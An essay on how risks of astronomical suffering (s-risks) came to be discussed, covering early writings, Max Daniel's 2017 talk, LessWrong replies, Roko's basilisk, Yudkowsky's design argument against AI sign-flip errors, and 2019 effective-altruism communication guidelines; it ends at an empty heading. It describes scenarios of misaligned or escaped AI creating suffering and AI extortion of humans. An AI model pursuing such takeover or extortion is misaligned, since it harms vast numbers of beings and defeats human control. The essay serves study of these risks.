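# How risks of astronomical suffering became easier to discuss, from the late 2010s to 2026

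## What suffering risks are and how they were first discussed

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. The concern is that if humans or their machines spread through space in the distant future, the number of beings able to feel could grow enormously, and some of them might live in misery. Much of the early writing came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It came especially from EA's longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Many people in EA who took s-risks seriously long avoided discussing them in public, but the subject became easier to raise between the late 2010s and 2026.

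### The definition and its borders

Writers have set different thresholds for what counts as a suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, require the suffering to be severe and to vastly exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. The current version of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, 2016, last changed in 2019) instead requires it to be significant relative to all the expected future suffering that people can still influence. The difference matters if the future is very large, because suffering that far exceeds everything in Earth's past could then be a tiny part of the total.

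S-risks partly overlap with existential risks, or x-risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, gives an example of each combination of s-risk and extinction. All the examples involve an AI whose goals differ from those its makers wanted. If the AI kills all humans and then simulates many suffering alien civilizations, the outcome is both an s-risk and extinction. If it fills the universe with severe suffering but humans survive, the outcome is an s-risk without extinction. If it only kills all humans, the outcome is extinction without an s-risk. If it keeps humans as pets, stunting their growth but causing no immense suffering, the outcome is neither, but it is still an existential catastrophe because humanity has lost its potential.

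An s-risk can also fall outside existential risk. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. With only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, most people would say that civilization had flourished, even though the unhappy beings would far outnumber all the humans who have ever lived.

Sotala and Gloor use a simple calculus to separate such a case from worse ones. A mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1 and non-existence as 0. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time, they call it a net suffering outcome. If the total is negative across everyone who will ever live, they call it a "pan-generational" net suffering outcome, and by this arithmetic an empty universe would have been better.

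### Where the suffering might come from

DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, follows the researcher Tobias Baumann in sorting the causes into incidental, agential and natural.

Incidental suffering is a by-product of some large project. An interstellar civilization might exploit sentient minds to do its computing, or run simulations of evolution so detailed that the simulated animals suffer. The usual precedent is factory farming, where animals suffer because farmers want to produce meat cheaply. The number of land animals killed for meat each year rose from around 10 billion in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020.

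Agential s-risks involve intentional harm, for instance by a malevolent or vengeful ruler who controls powerful technology. They also include threats that someone carries out, since the harm is deliberate even if nobody wanted it for its own sake. Natural s-risks involve suffering that no agent causes. Wild animals on Earth starve and suffer from parasites, for example, and a future civilization might fail to relieve similar suffering elsewhere because doing so was never a priority.

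Many of these scenarios depend on minds that run on computers, since such minds could exist in far greater numbers than animals. DiGiovanni notes that it is philosophically controversial whether they could suffer.

### Who has reason to care

Several of the first writers on s-risks hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, moral views that give special priority to reducing suffering. On some of these views, an act that adds suffering is acceptable only if it also produces a much greater amount of good. Negative utilitarianism goes further and gives absolute priority to reducing suffering, or to reducing intense suffering, so that no amount of happiness can justify a net increase in it. Others hold only the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. This leaves open how to weigh suffering against happiness among people who already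 exist.

People can think s-risks are worth preventing without holding any of these views. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering as equal and opposite, would prefer a universe without the suffering. Sotala and Gloor expect such a person to tolerate even astronomical suffering if it were unavoidable in bringing about still more happiness, but never a pan-generational net suffering outcome. Someone who starts from rights can object that a mind in agony with no means of escape has lost its autonomy. These people disagree about how much to give up to prevent s-risks, especially when the alternative is preventing extinction. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, points out that measures against extinction may increase s-risks, and vice versa.

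Althaus and Gloor describe the disagreement using two ratios. The first is an empirical estimate of how much happiness the future will contain for each unit of suffering. The second is a value judgement about how much happiness it takes to make up for a unit of suffering. Preventing extinction is good by a person's own values only if the first ratio is larger than the second. If the future holds ten units of happiness per unit of suffering, survival looks excellent to someone who thinks one unit of happiness makes up for one of suffering, and terrible to someone who thinks it takes a hundred. Some prominent effective altruists had privately estimated the first ratio at a million to one, which Althaus and Gloor thought far too high.

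A person unsure which moral view is right has a further reason to care about s-risks, because almost every view condemns severe suffering, while they disagree about what is positively good. The philosopher William MacAskill argues from the same uncertainty that preventing extinction should come first, because if humanity survives, it can reflect and correct its priorities later. DiGiovanni answers that futures with s-risks tend to be ones where people with typical human values have already lost control, so nobody would be left to make the correction. This reply is good if an AI has taken over, but weaker if humans stay in charge and are slow to notice the harm they are doing.

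### The first essays and papers

Althaus and Gloor essentially credit the term to Brian Tomasik, an essayist who began setting out the scenarios in December 2011 after Robert Wiblin, another effective altruist, asked for examples. Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) lists the spread of wild animals to other planets, simulations with sentient inhabitants, and "suffering subroutines", which are parts of a larger program that resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough to feel pain. It also includes a category for scenarios nobody has thought of yet.

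In the essay, Tomasik puts the chance that human colonization of space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. This figure doesn't account for happiness, so it is not an estimate that the future will be bad on balance. He is just as blunt in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, another of his early essays, published on Reducing Suffering.

One objection was that aliens might colonize the same region if humans did not, and might be crueller. In an example Tomasik worked through, colonization scores −0.5 under humane values and −1 under aliens. There is an even chance that humane values stop guiding Earth's expansion, which would then also score −1. Earth's expected score is therefore −0.75, and human expansion is the better option only if the chance of aliens coming instead is above 75%. Tomasik found such a high probability hard to defend, but the result depends on the inputs,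 and Tomasik gave this as a main reason for doubt about whether colonization would be good or bad.

Tomasik argued that trying to stop space colonization would probably fail and would make enemies of the people whose help mattered most. He suggested that suffering reducers instead offer a bargain, letting others expand into space in return for stronger safeguards. The model was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. The strategies that did best in computer tournaments of the game were never the first to cheat.

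The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), founded in 2013 and renamed the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020, gave this line of thought an organization of its own. Althaus and Gloor, who made FRI's case in 2016, were much more optimistic than Tomasik sounds. Weighing extreme happiness and extreme suffering equally, they accepted that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering in expectation, perhaps much more. They objected to people talking as if extinction and utopia were the only possibilities.

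They thought part of the reason was that people avoid thinking about horrible prospects, and another part was a mistake about probability. Suffering on a vast scale could come about in many separate ways, and people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely things will happen. For example, ten independent routes with a 2% chance each have a combined chance of about 18%. The reasoning is valid, but it doesn't establish how likely each route is, and routes that all depend on the same AI are hardly independent.

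Sotala and Gloor's paper brought the subject into an academic journal, *Informatica*. It considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as both a possible cause of s-risks and a way to prevent them. A superintelligence might cause an s-risk by building workers that feel pain, by running simulations of conscious beings (Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who defined existential risk, had called this "mind crime"), or by pursuing a version of human values with one disastrous flaw. A well-designed one could prevent s-risks that competition or human cruelty would otherwise produce. Sotala and Gloor therefore recommend ordinary work on aligning AI with human values, plus fail-safes, such as a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main one goes wrong. They warn that the fallback should not be "reduce suffering", because a rival AI could then get its way by causing suffering.

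### Max Daniel's 2017 talk

In 2017 Max Daniel of FRI presented the idea to newcomers at EA Global in Boston, one of the movement's conferences. His talk, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, opened with a story from the television series *Black Mirror*. In the story, a technician has to make an uploaded human mind work as a virtual assistant. When she refuses, he speeds up her time until a few seconds for him are months of solitary confinement for her.

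Daniel then ranked risks by scope (how many beings are affected) and severity (how bad the outcome is for each of them). A fatal car crash is severe but affects few people. S-risks have the greatest scope and severity, which makes them the worst existential risks by definition.

Daniel argued that where effort should go depends on how large a disaster would be, how probable it is, how much anyone can do about it and how many people are already trying. He therefore rejected the idea that the scale of suffering risks alone makes preventing them the best thing anyone can do.

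Daniel claimed that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by superintelligent AI, and responded to two objections. The first was that the idea is absurd. Daniel replied that people judge probability by how easily an example comes to mind, which misleads them about anything without precedent. Daniel also argued that artificial sentience and superintelligent AI would together be enough to make s-risks possible, and that there were independent reasons to take both seriously.

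The second objection was that suffering on such a scale would require somebody evil. Daniel agreed that evil intent was improbable and described two other routes. One is accident. The first sentient programs might be unable to tell anyone that they suffer, or an AI with a neutral goal, such as making paperclips, might run sentient simulations to help achieve it. The other is conflict, where the parties do terrible things to gain an advantage although none of them values the result, as in most wars.

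The written version, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), adds that this is not a Pascal's wager. Pascal's wager holds that even a tiny chance of hell should govern how we act, whereas Daniel claimed that the probability of s-risks is not tiny.

Daniel was more modest about what anyone could do. Daniel thought some AI safety work already helped and some might be better aimed at reducing s-risks. One toy example was ensuring that an AI that escapes control at least creates no sentient simulations. Disaster shelters, by contrast, help people survive but don't improve the future they survive into. Daniel also considered s-risks neglected, and knew of no EA organization other than FRI that focused on them explicitly. Daniel did not expect to convert the whole audience and hoped for a movement in which some people worked on extinction risks and others on s-risks.

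The argument depends most on its step about probability, which is also the least rigorous. Daniel argued in the talk that only a few assumptions separate the familiar story of AI and extinction from an s-risk. But each added assumption lowers the probability, and he didn't estimate by how much.

### The replies on LessWrong

Kaj Sotala posted the talk on LessWrong on 20 June 2017, and a long discussion followed. A regular who writes as cousin_it was shaken by the talk, though similar articles had not had much effect before. cousin_it reasoned that an s-risk could be more than a million times worse than an existential risk without being a million times less probable, and asked why everyone shouldn't therefore work on s-risks.

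Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied with numerical estimates. Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risk, and that the available ways of working on them directly were perhaps 10 times less effective than the AI alignment work meant to reduce existential risk. Together, the two guesses make work on s-risks about a thousand times less valuable, before counting how much worse the outcomes would be. Christiano accepted that anyone who really thinks s-risks are a million times worse should therefore mainly worry about them. These were offhand guesses in a comment, with no model behind them, but they show that the disagreement was less about how likely s-risks are than about whether they are a million times worse.

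Christiano did not believe the figure of a million, partly for a technical reason. Suppose someone gives even odds to two moral views, one on which an s-risk is two million times as bad as extinction and one on which the two are equally bad. If extinction is the unit of measurement, the s-risk is on average about a million times as bad. If the s-risk is the unit, extinction is on average about half as bad, which makes the s-risk only about twice as bad. Because the same beliefs give such different ratios depending on the unit, an enormous average ratio proves little about how much worse an s-risk is.

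Carl Shulman, another participant, questioned whether pain is so much easier to produce than pleasure. Shulman thought it was with present technology, but that full control over a biological or digital nervous system could make the two about equally intense.

Others disputed how new this was. One commenter had assumed that s-risks had long been conventional wisdom on the forum, but Sotala remembered only a single notorious incident, after which one common reaction was that nobody should ever talk about it again.

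### Three things a person may decline to discuss

People can deliberately avoid raising the subject of s-risks at all, stating a pessimistic conclusion about the future, or describing specific scenarios. Daniel's talk broke with the first kind of reticence by introducing the possibility of astronomical suffering to people who had never heard of it.

However, Daniel did not argue in the talk for future pessimism, the belief that the future will probably contain more bad than good. His argument required only that the probability of astronomical suffering be too large to ignore, which is compatible with expecting a wonderful future. A convinced pessimist could also have given the same talk without mentioning their pessimism.

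Specific scenarios raise a separate question of how much detail to give. Althaus and Gloor mention in a single sentence that one side in a conflict might threaten to cause suffering in order to extort the other. Readers learn that the danger exists but very little about how anyone would carry out such a threat. A writer could be frank about the subject, and about pessimism, without giving more detail than that.

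In the LessWrong discussion, Gloor explained that the 2016 article was deliberately balanced and made no very strong claims. Gloor's reason was that preventing s-risks clearly takes priority over preventing extinction only for people who care much more about reducing suffering than about promoting happiness, and the article was also meant for everyone else.

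## Why people avoided the subject: threats, distress and credibility

Gloor held back only on how strongly to argue, but other people saw reasons to say much less, or nothing at all. Some thought that writing about s-risks could give dangerous ideas to someone able to use them. Others worried about the effect on readers, or about the reputation of everyone working on AI risk. Some also feared that pessimism might encourage violence, and this fear led to written guidelines in 2019.

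### Giving someone ideas

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. The information can be specific, like the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or general, like the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Even information that is already known can be hazardous, because someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, and public debate about the most feared ones makes the choice easier. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard.

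The fear with s-risks is that a writer will describe in detail what kind of suffering would give someone the most leverage over others, and that a person or an AI that wants concessions will learn of it and threaten to cause that suffering. If the other side refuses, the threatener carries out the threat so that people will believe the next one. This is a serious argument against publishing detailed scenarios, but it hardly applies to a mention as brief as Althaus and Gloor's.

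The early steps of the chain are doubtful. Threatening what people love is an old tactic, and an AI capable of carrying out such a scheme would hardly need an essay to think of it. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, a 2025 essay defending open discussion, takes its title from this point (ASI means artificial superintelligence). One reader replied that it is much easier to hold back a possible hazard than to withdraw it after publication. That is true, but it is a reason to withhold only details that a would-be extorter could not easily work out alone.

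Bostrom also points out that blackmail fails if the victim never learns of it, for example if they don't know that the blackmailer has compromising photographs. By this reasoning, a warning could expose the people it was supposed to protect to the threat, and a version of that idea caused the best-known scandal in this area.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko argued that a benevolent superintelligent AI might punish people who had known about existential risks but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. Fear of punishment would make people give more, making a good outcome more likely. Roko added that the AI would particularly target people who had thought about this argument, so just reading it would be dangerous. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. LessWrong's reference page,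 *Roko's basilisk*, quotes the main posts and makes clear that Roko was arguing against building such an AI, though some later critics thought the purpose was to promote it.

Roko's argument that an AI could threaten people before it exists relied on a theory of rational choice devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong. Suppose you play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. You and the copy will make the same choice, so you do better to cooperate, even though your choice doesn't cause the copy's. Roko applied similar reasoning across time. Suppose Alice knows the complete program of Bob, who doesn't exist yet, and Bob is programmed to reward her if she leaves him money and hurt her if she doesn't. Because Alice knows this, Bob's threat can affect her before he exists.

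Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the topic from the site for several years. He explained in his comment that the post might give people nightmares, and that people who thought about distant blackmailers in enough detail might give them a motive to carry out their threats. Roko had mentioned that someone at the Singularity Institute, the AI research organization where Yudkowsky worked, was already having such nightmares.

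Yudkowsky later explained on Reddit that he had never believed Roko's argument but had worried that some variant of it might work. Since he saw no possible benefit to readers, he thought even a small risk was too much. He also admitted that yelling at Roko had been foolish.

Other LessWrong users generally rejected the argument at the time, for good reasons. Once the AI exists, punishing people for their past decisions uses up resources and gains it nothing. It would benefit more if people feared the punishment but it never carried it out, so a victim would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to be sure the threat was real. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even on purpose.

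People can also adopt a policy that makes threats unprofitable. In a separate discussion, Yudkowsky gave the example of two people dividing $10. One demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. The other considers $5 fair, so agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand is then worth slightly less than $5 on average, so the first person would have done better by asking for $5. It is less certain how far this reasoning extends. When the LessWrong page was written, nobody had worked out a formal theory of how rational agents could make themselves immune to blackmail.

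The ban backfired. For several years the main source on the affair was RationalWiki, an outside site whose editors took the ban as a sign that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and the users could not correct this on their own forum. In 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* ran an article calling it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In *Today's xkcd*, a LessWrong discussion of the comic, one commenter said that after censoring the subject for years, Yudkowsky could hardly complain about people learning of it from RationalWiki.

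Bostrom warned in 2011 that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He thought the best response to an information hazard was often to carry on as though it did not exist.

The basilisk affair made talk of AI and torture embarrassing, and it is probably the notorious incident Sotala remembered in 2017. The basilisk was hardly an s-risk, though, since the AI would have punished only a limited group of people. Yudkowsky's justification for the ban also doesn't apply to s-risks in general. He thought nobody could gain anything from reading about the basilisk, whereas someone who learns about s-risks may be able to help prevent them.

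### Keeping AI designs away from the worst outcomes

Yudkowsky returned to fates worse than death in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), this time as a problem for AI designers. He calls a risk hyperexistential if the outcome would be worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that the design of a highly capable AI should be very different from any design that would lead to such an outcome, so that no simple mistake could turn one into the other.

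Suppose programmers write V, a function that scores every possible future exactly as human values would. They want an AI that maximizes V, but if an error reverses the sign, the AI will maximize −V and seek the future that people would find worst. In a badly designed system, a cosmic ray flipping a single bit of memory could be enough to cause this. A second danger is extortion, because the obvious way to threaten an AI that cares about V is to threaten to bring about the future with the lowest score.

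Yudkowsky considers giving the AI a decoy. The AI would maximize U = V + W, where V represents its real values and W treats something harmless, such as a piece of paper with a particular meaningless string written on it, as the worst possible event. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would cover the universe in these pieces of paper. An extorter would threaten to produce them too. The decoy works much like a surrogate goal, a harmless goal an agent adopts to draw threats away from what it really values.

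However, a clever AI would realize that the only reason anyone has to write the string is that W forbids it. It could therefore prevent the string from being written by leaving W out of its successor's design, which would remove the protection. The programmers could instead choose an event that happens occasionally anyway, but they would then have to give W just enough weight for the AI to make a small effort to prevent the event without neglecting everything else.

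Yudkowsky preferred to keep the dangerous information out of the AI's goals. An early system could carry out limited tasks and avoid any side effects its operators had not approved. If it learned from examples, the people labelling them could mark both death and fates worse than death as "bad". Its goals would then not describe anything worse than death, so reversing them would not lead the AI to pursue it. Designers can't take the same precaution against extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is only a small change away from one that could destroy it. Fates worse than death are a much narrower range of outcomes, so they are easier to avoid. An early AI should therefore not try to learn all of human values.

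This argument is about how to design an AI, and much of it doesn't apply to public writing. A sign error is dangerous only if the AI's goals include a description of the worst outcome. An essay might add to an AI's knowledge, but an AI can know what torture is without having any goal that involves it. The point about extortion applies better, because an extorter has to find out what its target most dreads, though people's worst fears are mostly well known already.

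Developers train language models on public text, so writing about terrible outcomes could conceivably affect how a model behaves as well as what it knows. We can't infer the size of that effect from Yudkowsky's principle. He evidently didn't think the principle required silence about the general danger, since he described both the sign error and the extortion problem on a public page.

### Distress

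The nightmares that Yudkowsky mentioned are a reason for silence even if nobody ever makes a threat. People who read about extreme suffering can keep imagining it and become too frightened to think clearly or work on the problem. Bostrom counts this kind of emotional harm as an information hazard, and notes that a vivid description can have effects that dry prose does not. The worry therefore applies most to graphic detail, and to raising the subject with people who haven't chosen to hear about it.

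One first-hand account comes from the replies to *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, a LessWrong post in which Dawn Drescher asked why so few people in EA and AI safety gave priority to s-risks from AI. Drescher put the chance of an s-risk by shortly after superintelligence arrives at 0.1% to 10%, and guessed that about a tenth as many people worked on preventing s-risks as on alignment. Drescher also thought preventing them was easier than alignment, just as it is easier at a shooting range to avoid killing the people beside you than to hit the centre of the target.

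One commenter replied that psychological trauma related to pain made it frightening to think about s-risks for long. "The fear is what keeps me away", the commenter wrote, but called this a flaw and said it might be possible to think clearly about the subject after all. The commenter guessed that a few alignment researchers avoided the subject for similar reasons.

In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Jessica Taylor described having a psychotic break that included delusions of creating hell. Before the break, Taylor had worked as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. The job included thinking about AI strategy, and so about the possibility that someone might cause a future AI to torture astronomical numbers of people. Taylor and colleagues considered this unlikely but bad enough to matter to their decisions. Taylor saw the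 delusions as a natural extension of that line of thought.

Taylor mentions several influences on the illness, including pressure at work to feel responsible for astronomical amounts of harm, but others in the community offered a different explanation. Taylor also believes that secrecy at MIRI contributed to the illness, and argues that people who encounter the same ideas can protect themselves by learning how someone else got into trouble.

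These anecdotes show that thinking about s-risks has badly frightened some people, but not how many, or how much of the distress would have happened anyway. The number of such stories could mislead in either direction, because people who read about s-risks and feel fine have little reason to post about it, and the most frightened may avoid the forums altogether. To measure the effect, researchers would need to follow people who had read about s-risks and compare them with similar people who had not.

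Even if distress were common, that wouldn't mean everyone should keep quiet. People who find the subject unbearable have good reason to avoid it, but others may be able to work on it without much difficulty. Bostrom gives the example of a dying mother whose only son has been killed in a distant war. The news would fill her last days with agony, yet she might need it to change her will. Knowing about s-risks can also be both painful and useful. Writers can let readers choose whether to read on, as Taylor did by putting a content warning at the top of the post.

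### Credibility

People who wanted others to take AI risk seriously had a more practical reason to avoid s-risks. A listener who had barely accepted that AI could cause human extinction might hear that it could also fill the galaxy with suffering computer programs, decide the speaker was a crank, and stop listening to the warning about extinction too. This worry applies to raising the subject at all, especially with newcomers, journalists and politicians. It matters much less in technical discussions among people who already take s-risks seriously.

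According to Bostrom, some topics attract crackpots, so serious researchers avoid them for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. Those who work on them anyway may suffer undeserved damage to their reputations. Society may also lose important research because the most capable people have chosen more respectable subjects.

The writer Peter Hurford advised people to think of themselves as having a limited supply of "weirdness points" and to spend them carefully. Persuading someone of veganism, anarchism or mind-body dualism is hard enough, and a person who argues for all three at once just seems prone to strange beliefs. The LessWrong page *Roko's basilisk* uses this idea to explain why people ridiculed the basilisk, which combined several ideas that were odd enough separately. Many s-risk scenarios have the same difficulty, because the listener has to accept the ideas of superintelligent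 AI, the settlement of space and computer programs that feel pain.

Campaigners have found even extinction hard to talk about. *Psychology of x-risk*, by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI, reports that most people first respond to the idea with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that politicians in particular may fear being thought crazy. *Alignment is hard. Communicating that is harder*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay from when AI safety was rarely in the news, describes a rough consensus in EA against being blunt with the public. It says people in EA were afraid of causing social havoc, which is a worry about being believed rather than ridiculed.

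There is also some experimental evidence. In *The social disincentives of warning about unlikely risks*, Caviola (2024) describes ten studies in which he and three colleagues found that people are reluctant to warn of improbable disasters because they could look bad if nothing happens, as is usual with an unlikely risk. The studies concerned low-probability, high-magnitude risks in general. The effect might be weaker for s-risks in the distant future, since nobody alive today would see the warning proved wrong, though the fear of looking ridiculous straight away would still deter people.

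All this makes it plausible that people kept quiet about s-risks to protect the case for preventing extinction. But PauseAI and Caviola were writing about other risks, and Hurford was giving general advice, so none of them shows that people did this.

The advice to save weirdness points is also questionable. The blogger Ozy Frantz imagines someone who says only conventional things for years and then passionately argues that insect suffering matters. Their audience would probably decide they had gone crazy. Someone openly strange from the start may attract people more willing to listen. Silence can also damage credibility, as when LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk made the whole site look ridiculous.

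Some people who never mentioned s-risks were not avoiding the subject. One reader told Drescher that people are complacent by default about anything that doesn't directly affect them and their loved ones, including nuclear war. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Drescher also posted *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, another reader suggested that people most often neglected s-risks because they thought the scenarios quite unlikely. That reader was quite concerned about s-risks, so the suggestion was not just an excuse for ignoring them. If the suggestion is right, much of the silence came from disagreement about probabilities, and reassurance about threats, distress or reputation would have done little to end it.

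## The fear of encouraging violence and the 2019 communication guidelines

People can be pessimistic about the future without wanting humanity to die out. Tomasik, for example, advised people who wanted to reduce suffering to bargain with those who wanted to colonize space. But a reader could accept his pessimism and ignore this advice. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), FRI's parent organization, wrote guidelines for its community to make that less likely. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder now called Coefficient Giving, responded with guidelines asking the rest of the movement to give more attention to s-risks.

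### Three beliefs that are dangerous together

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) argue in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)* that people are much more likely to do serious harm if they hold three beliefs at once. The first is that the future, on its present course, will probably contain more bad than good. The second is that they should always do whatever has the best expected results from their own narrow perspective, even if common sense and almost everyone else are against it. The third is that they should take their beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them. Someone who holds all three might conclude that it would be good to cause human extinction, or to sabotage efforts to prevent it.

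The danger comes from holding all three beliefs at once, so making any one of them rarer should help. If one reader in ten held each belief and the beliefs were unrelated, one reader in a thousand would hold all three, and halving the number of pessimists would halve that number. In practice the beliefs may well be correlated, since EA attracts people who take ideas seriously.

EAF already argued against naive, go-it-alone consequentialism but could not be sure everyone would listen. It also did not want to discourage people from taking ideas seriously, which is central to effective altruism. The remaining factor was pessimism about the future, so Vollmer and colleagues decided to promote it less.

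They had selfish reasons as well as moral ones. An attempt to end humanity would probably fail or backfire, and could easily increase suffering. It would also make people distrust everyone who worked on s-risks, who could then lose donors, recruits and access to AI alignment research. EAF hoped that careful communication would lead to joint retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior colleagues and better access to large donors.

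Vollmer and colleagues knew of no specific case of such violence. The fear could still be justified, since one attempt could do enormous harm, but without an example nobody knew how large the risk was or how much EAF could reduce it by writing less about pessimism. Tomasik's blunt essays were already public, and a reader could work out the pessimistic argument without them.

The belief they wanted to promote less combines a forecast with a value judgement. According to Vollmer and colleagues, most researchers who work on reducing suffering think that, on the facts alone, the long-term future will be very positive. But Althaus and Gloor's two ratios imply that a person can accept that forecast and still think the future bad overall. People with strongly suffering-focused values who avoid saying that the future will be bad can therefore be withholding an obvious consequence of their ethics.

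### What EAF asked of its writers

The guidelines cover all public communication, from social media posts and meetups to books and scholarly papers. Under the guidelines, writers should consider before publishing whether anyone could conclude from their text that it might be good to cause human extinction or obstruct the people trying to prevent it. They should also consider how others might distort the text when repeating it. Content is especially risky if it praises such acts, draws attention to the option of destroying the world or suggests a method. An author whose text is mainly about these ideas should reconsider publishing it.

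Vollmer and colleagues generally recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning that the future could be bad overall. They thought this would do about as much good with less danger, because many articles already covered the theory.

Authors could still send riskier texts to other researchers as PDFs or shared documents. EAF had raised awareness of s-risks this way. Private circulation keeps a text from most people who might misuse it, but also from critics who might find its mistakes. When researchers express a view only in private, outsiders can't tell how many of them hold it.

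Vollmer and colleagues advise writers who are determined to discuss the underlying philosophy to go beyond normal academic practice. They recommend including some of the best arguments against the writer's own position and, where appropriate, mentioning how widely effective altruists accept those arguments. They also suggest works to cite, including Beckstead's doctoral dissertation on the importance of shaping the far future and texts by Bostrom, MacAskill and Shulman. Discussing good objections improves most papers, but their popularity among effective altruists is an odd thing to include because it has little bearing on whether the objections are right.

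Vollmer and colleagues did not ask anyone to lie. They said writers could report an opposing view without endorsing it, and should choose honesty if they could not reconcile it with cooperation. But a writer could follow this advice fully without disclosing their pessimism.

The remaining recommendations are milder. Writers should promote cooperation and compromise, for example by acknowledging that reducing extinction risk is another way to improve the long-term future. They should use graphic descriptions of suffering only where their main point depends on them, and should put them in context. Such descriptions can provoke rash decisions and make particular outcomes seem more likely than they are. In a checklist, Vollmer and colleagues advise writers to imagine their least sophisticated reader and to consider asking people who disagree with them for comments.

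The guidelines also mention work on a new definition of s-risks, which would focus on the outcomes that were worst in expectation. The hope was to introduce it by the end of 2019. This work probably explains why the Center on Long-Term Risk now measures s-risks against expected future suffering instead of the suffering in Earth's past.

Finally, EAF ruled out severe violence that almost everyone would consider wrong. This included robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause, but not stealing a laptop for the same purpose, which is wrong but not violent. An unclear case would be an animal activist who breaks into a factory farm and severely injures a guard in self-defence. EAF would not welcome anyone who committed or advocated such severe violence, and encouraged people to report them to Vollmer. It also wanted to hear about anyone seriously discussing it, but did not propose to exclude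 people just for that.

### What Beckstead asked of everyone else

Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, last updated on 3 July, mainly for EA organizations that publish on those subjects. Beckstead asks them to acknowledge that the long-term future could go badly even if humanity survives, and might contain a great deal of suffering. This could happen through a failure to align AI, a conflict between AI systems or the lasting influence of a flawed culture. Beckstead does not want their readers to conclude that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, or that survival guarantees a wonderful future.

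Writers should also point out any assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist, or that future lives will on average contain more good than bad. Anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism should consider seeking feedback from someone who knows the s-risk perspective, such as Vollmer or Gloor.

EAF most wanted writers to mention ways of preventing astronomical harm, such as approaches to AI alignment designed to limit the damage, so Beckstead put that request in bold. He asked writers to do this only if they were comfortable with it, they thought it might help, their audience was likely to be receptive, and they followed EAF's guidelines.

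The endorsers included some of the most influential organizations and authors in longtermism: Open Philanthropy, MIRI, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and the Center for Applied Rationality, along with Bostrom, MacAskill, Shulman and the philosopher Toby Ord. After these endorsements, it was hard to accuse a writer on extinction risk of embarrassing the field by bringing up s-risks.

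Like EAF, Beckstead put truth ahead of cooperation, but he went into more detail. He said it would be counterproductive if the guidelines led people to treat ideas as more plausible than they thought they were, cite work that didn't deserve it or support proposals they found unpromising. On citations, EAF told its writers only that it trusted them to choose appropriate sources.

The two documents gave optimists a reason to talk about how the future could go wrong, and gave pessimists a reason to avoid the subject. Few people outside the organizations involved knew this at first, because both documents were private. Anyone who wanted to share a copy had to ask EAF or Open Philanthropy.

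### The Open Philanthropy grant

In July 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million over two years for research and general operations. Beckstead and a colleague, Claire Zabel, were the grant investigators. Open Philanthropy wrote on the grant's page that it shared the aim of preventing suffering but had felt ambivalent about EAF's work until then. The work was speculative and focused on suffering, so it could be counterproductive unless EAF communicated about it carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share.

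Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher, gathered from a conversation with a manager at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written its guidelines. The grant page doesn't mention the guidelines, and EAF didn't describe them as a condition in its own account. But in its end-of-year update in December 2019, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave this grant as an example.

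The guidelines therefore probably helped EAF get the money. It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy required them, or whether EAF would have written them anyway because it believed the argument about violence. Written rules could reassure a funder worried about careless communication even if the funder never asked for them.

### Knutsson's criticism

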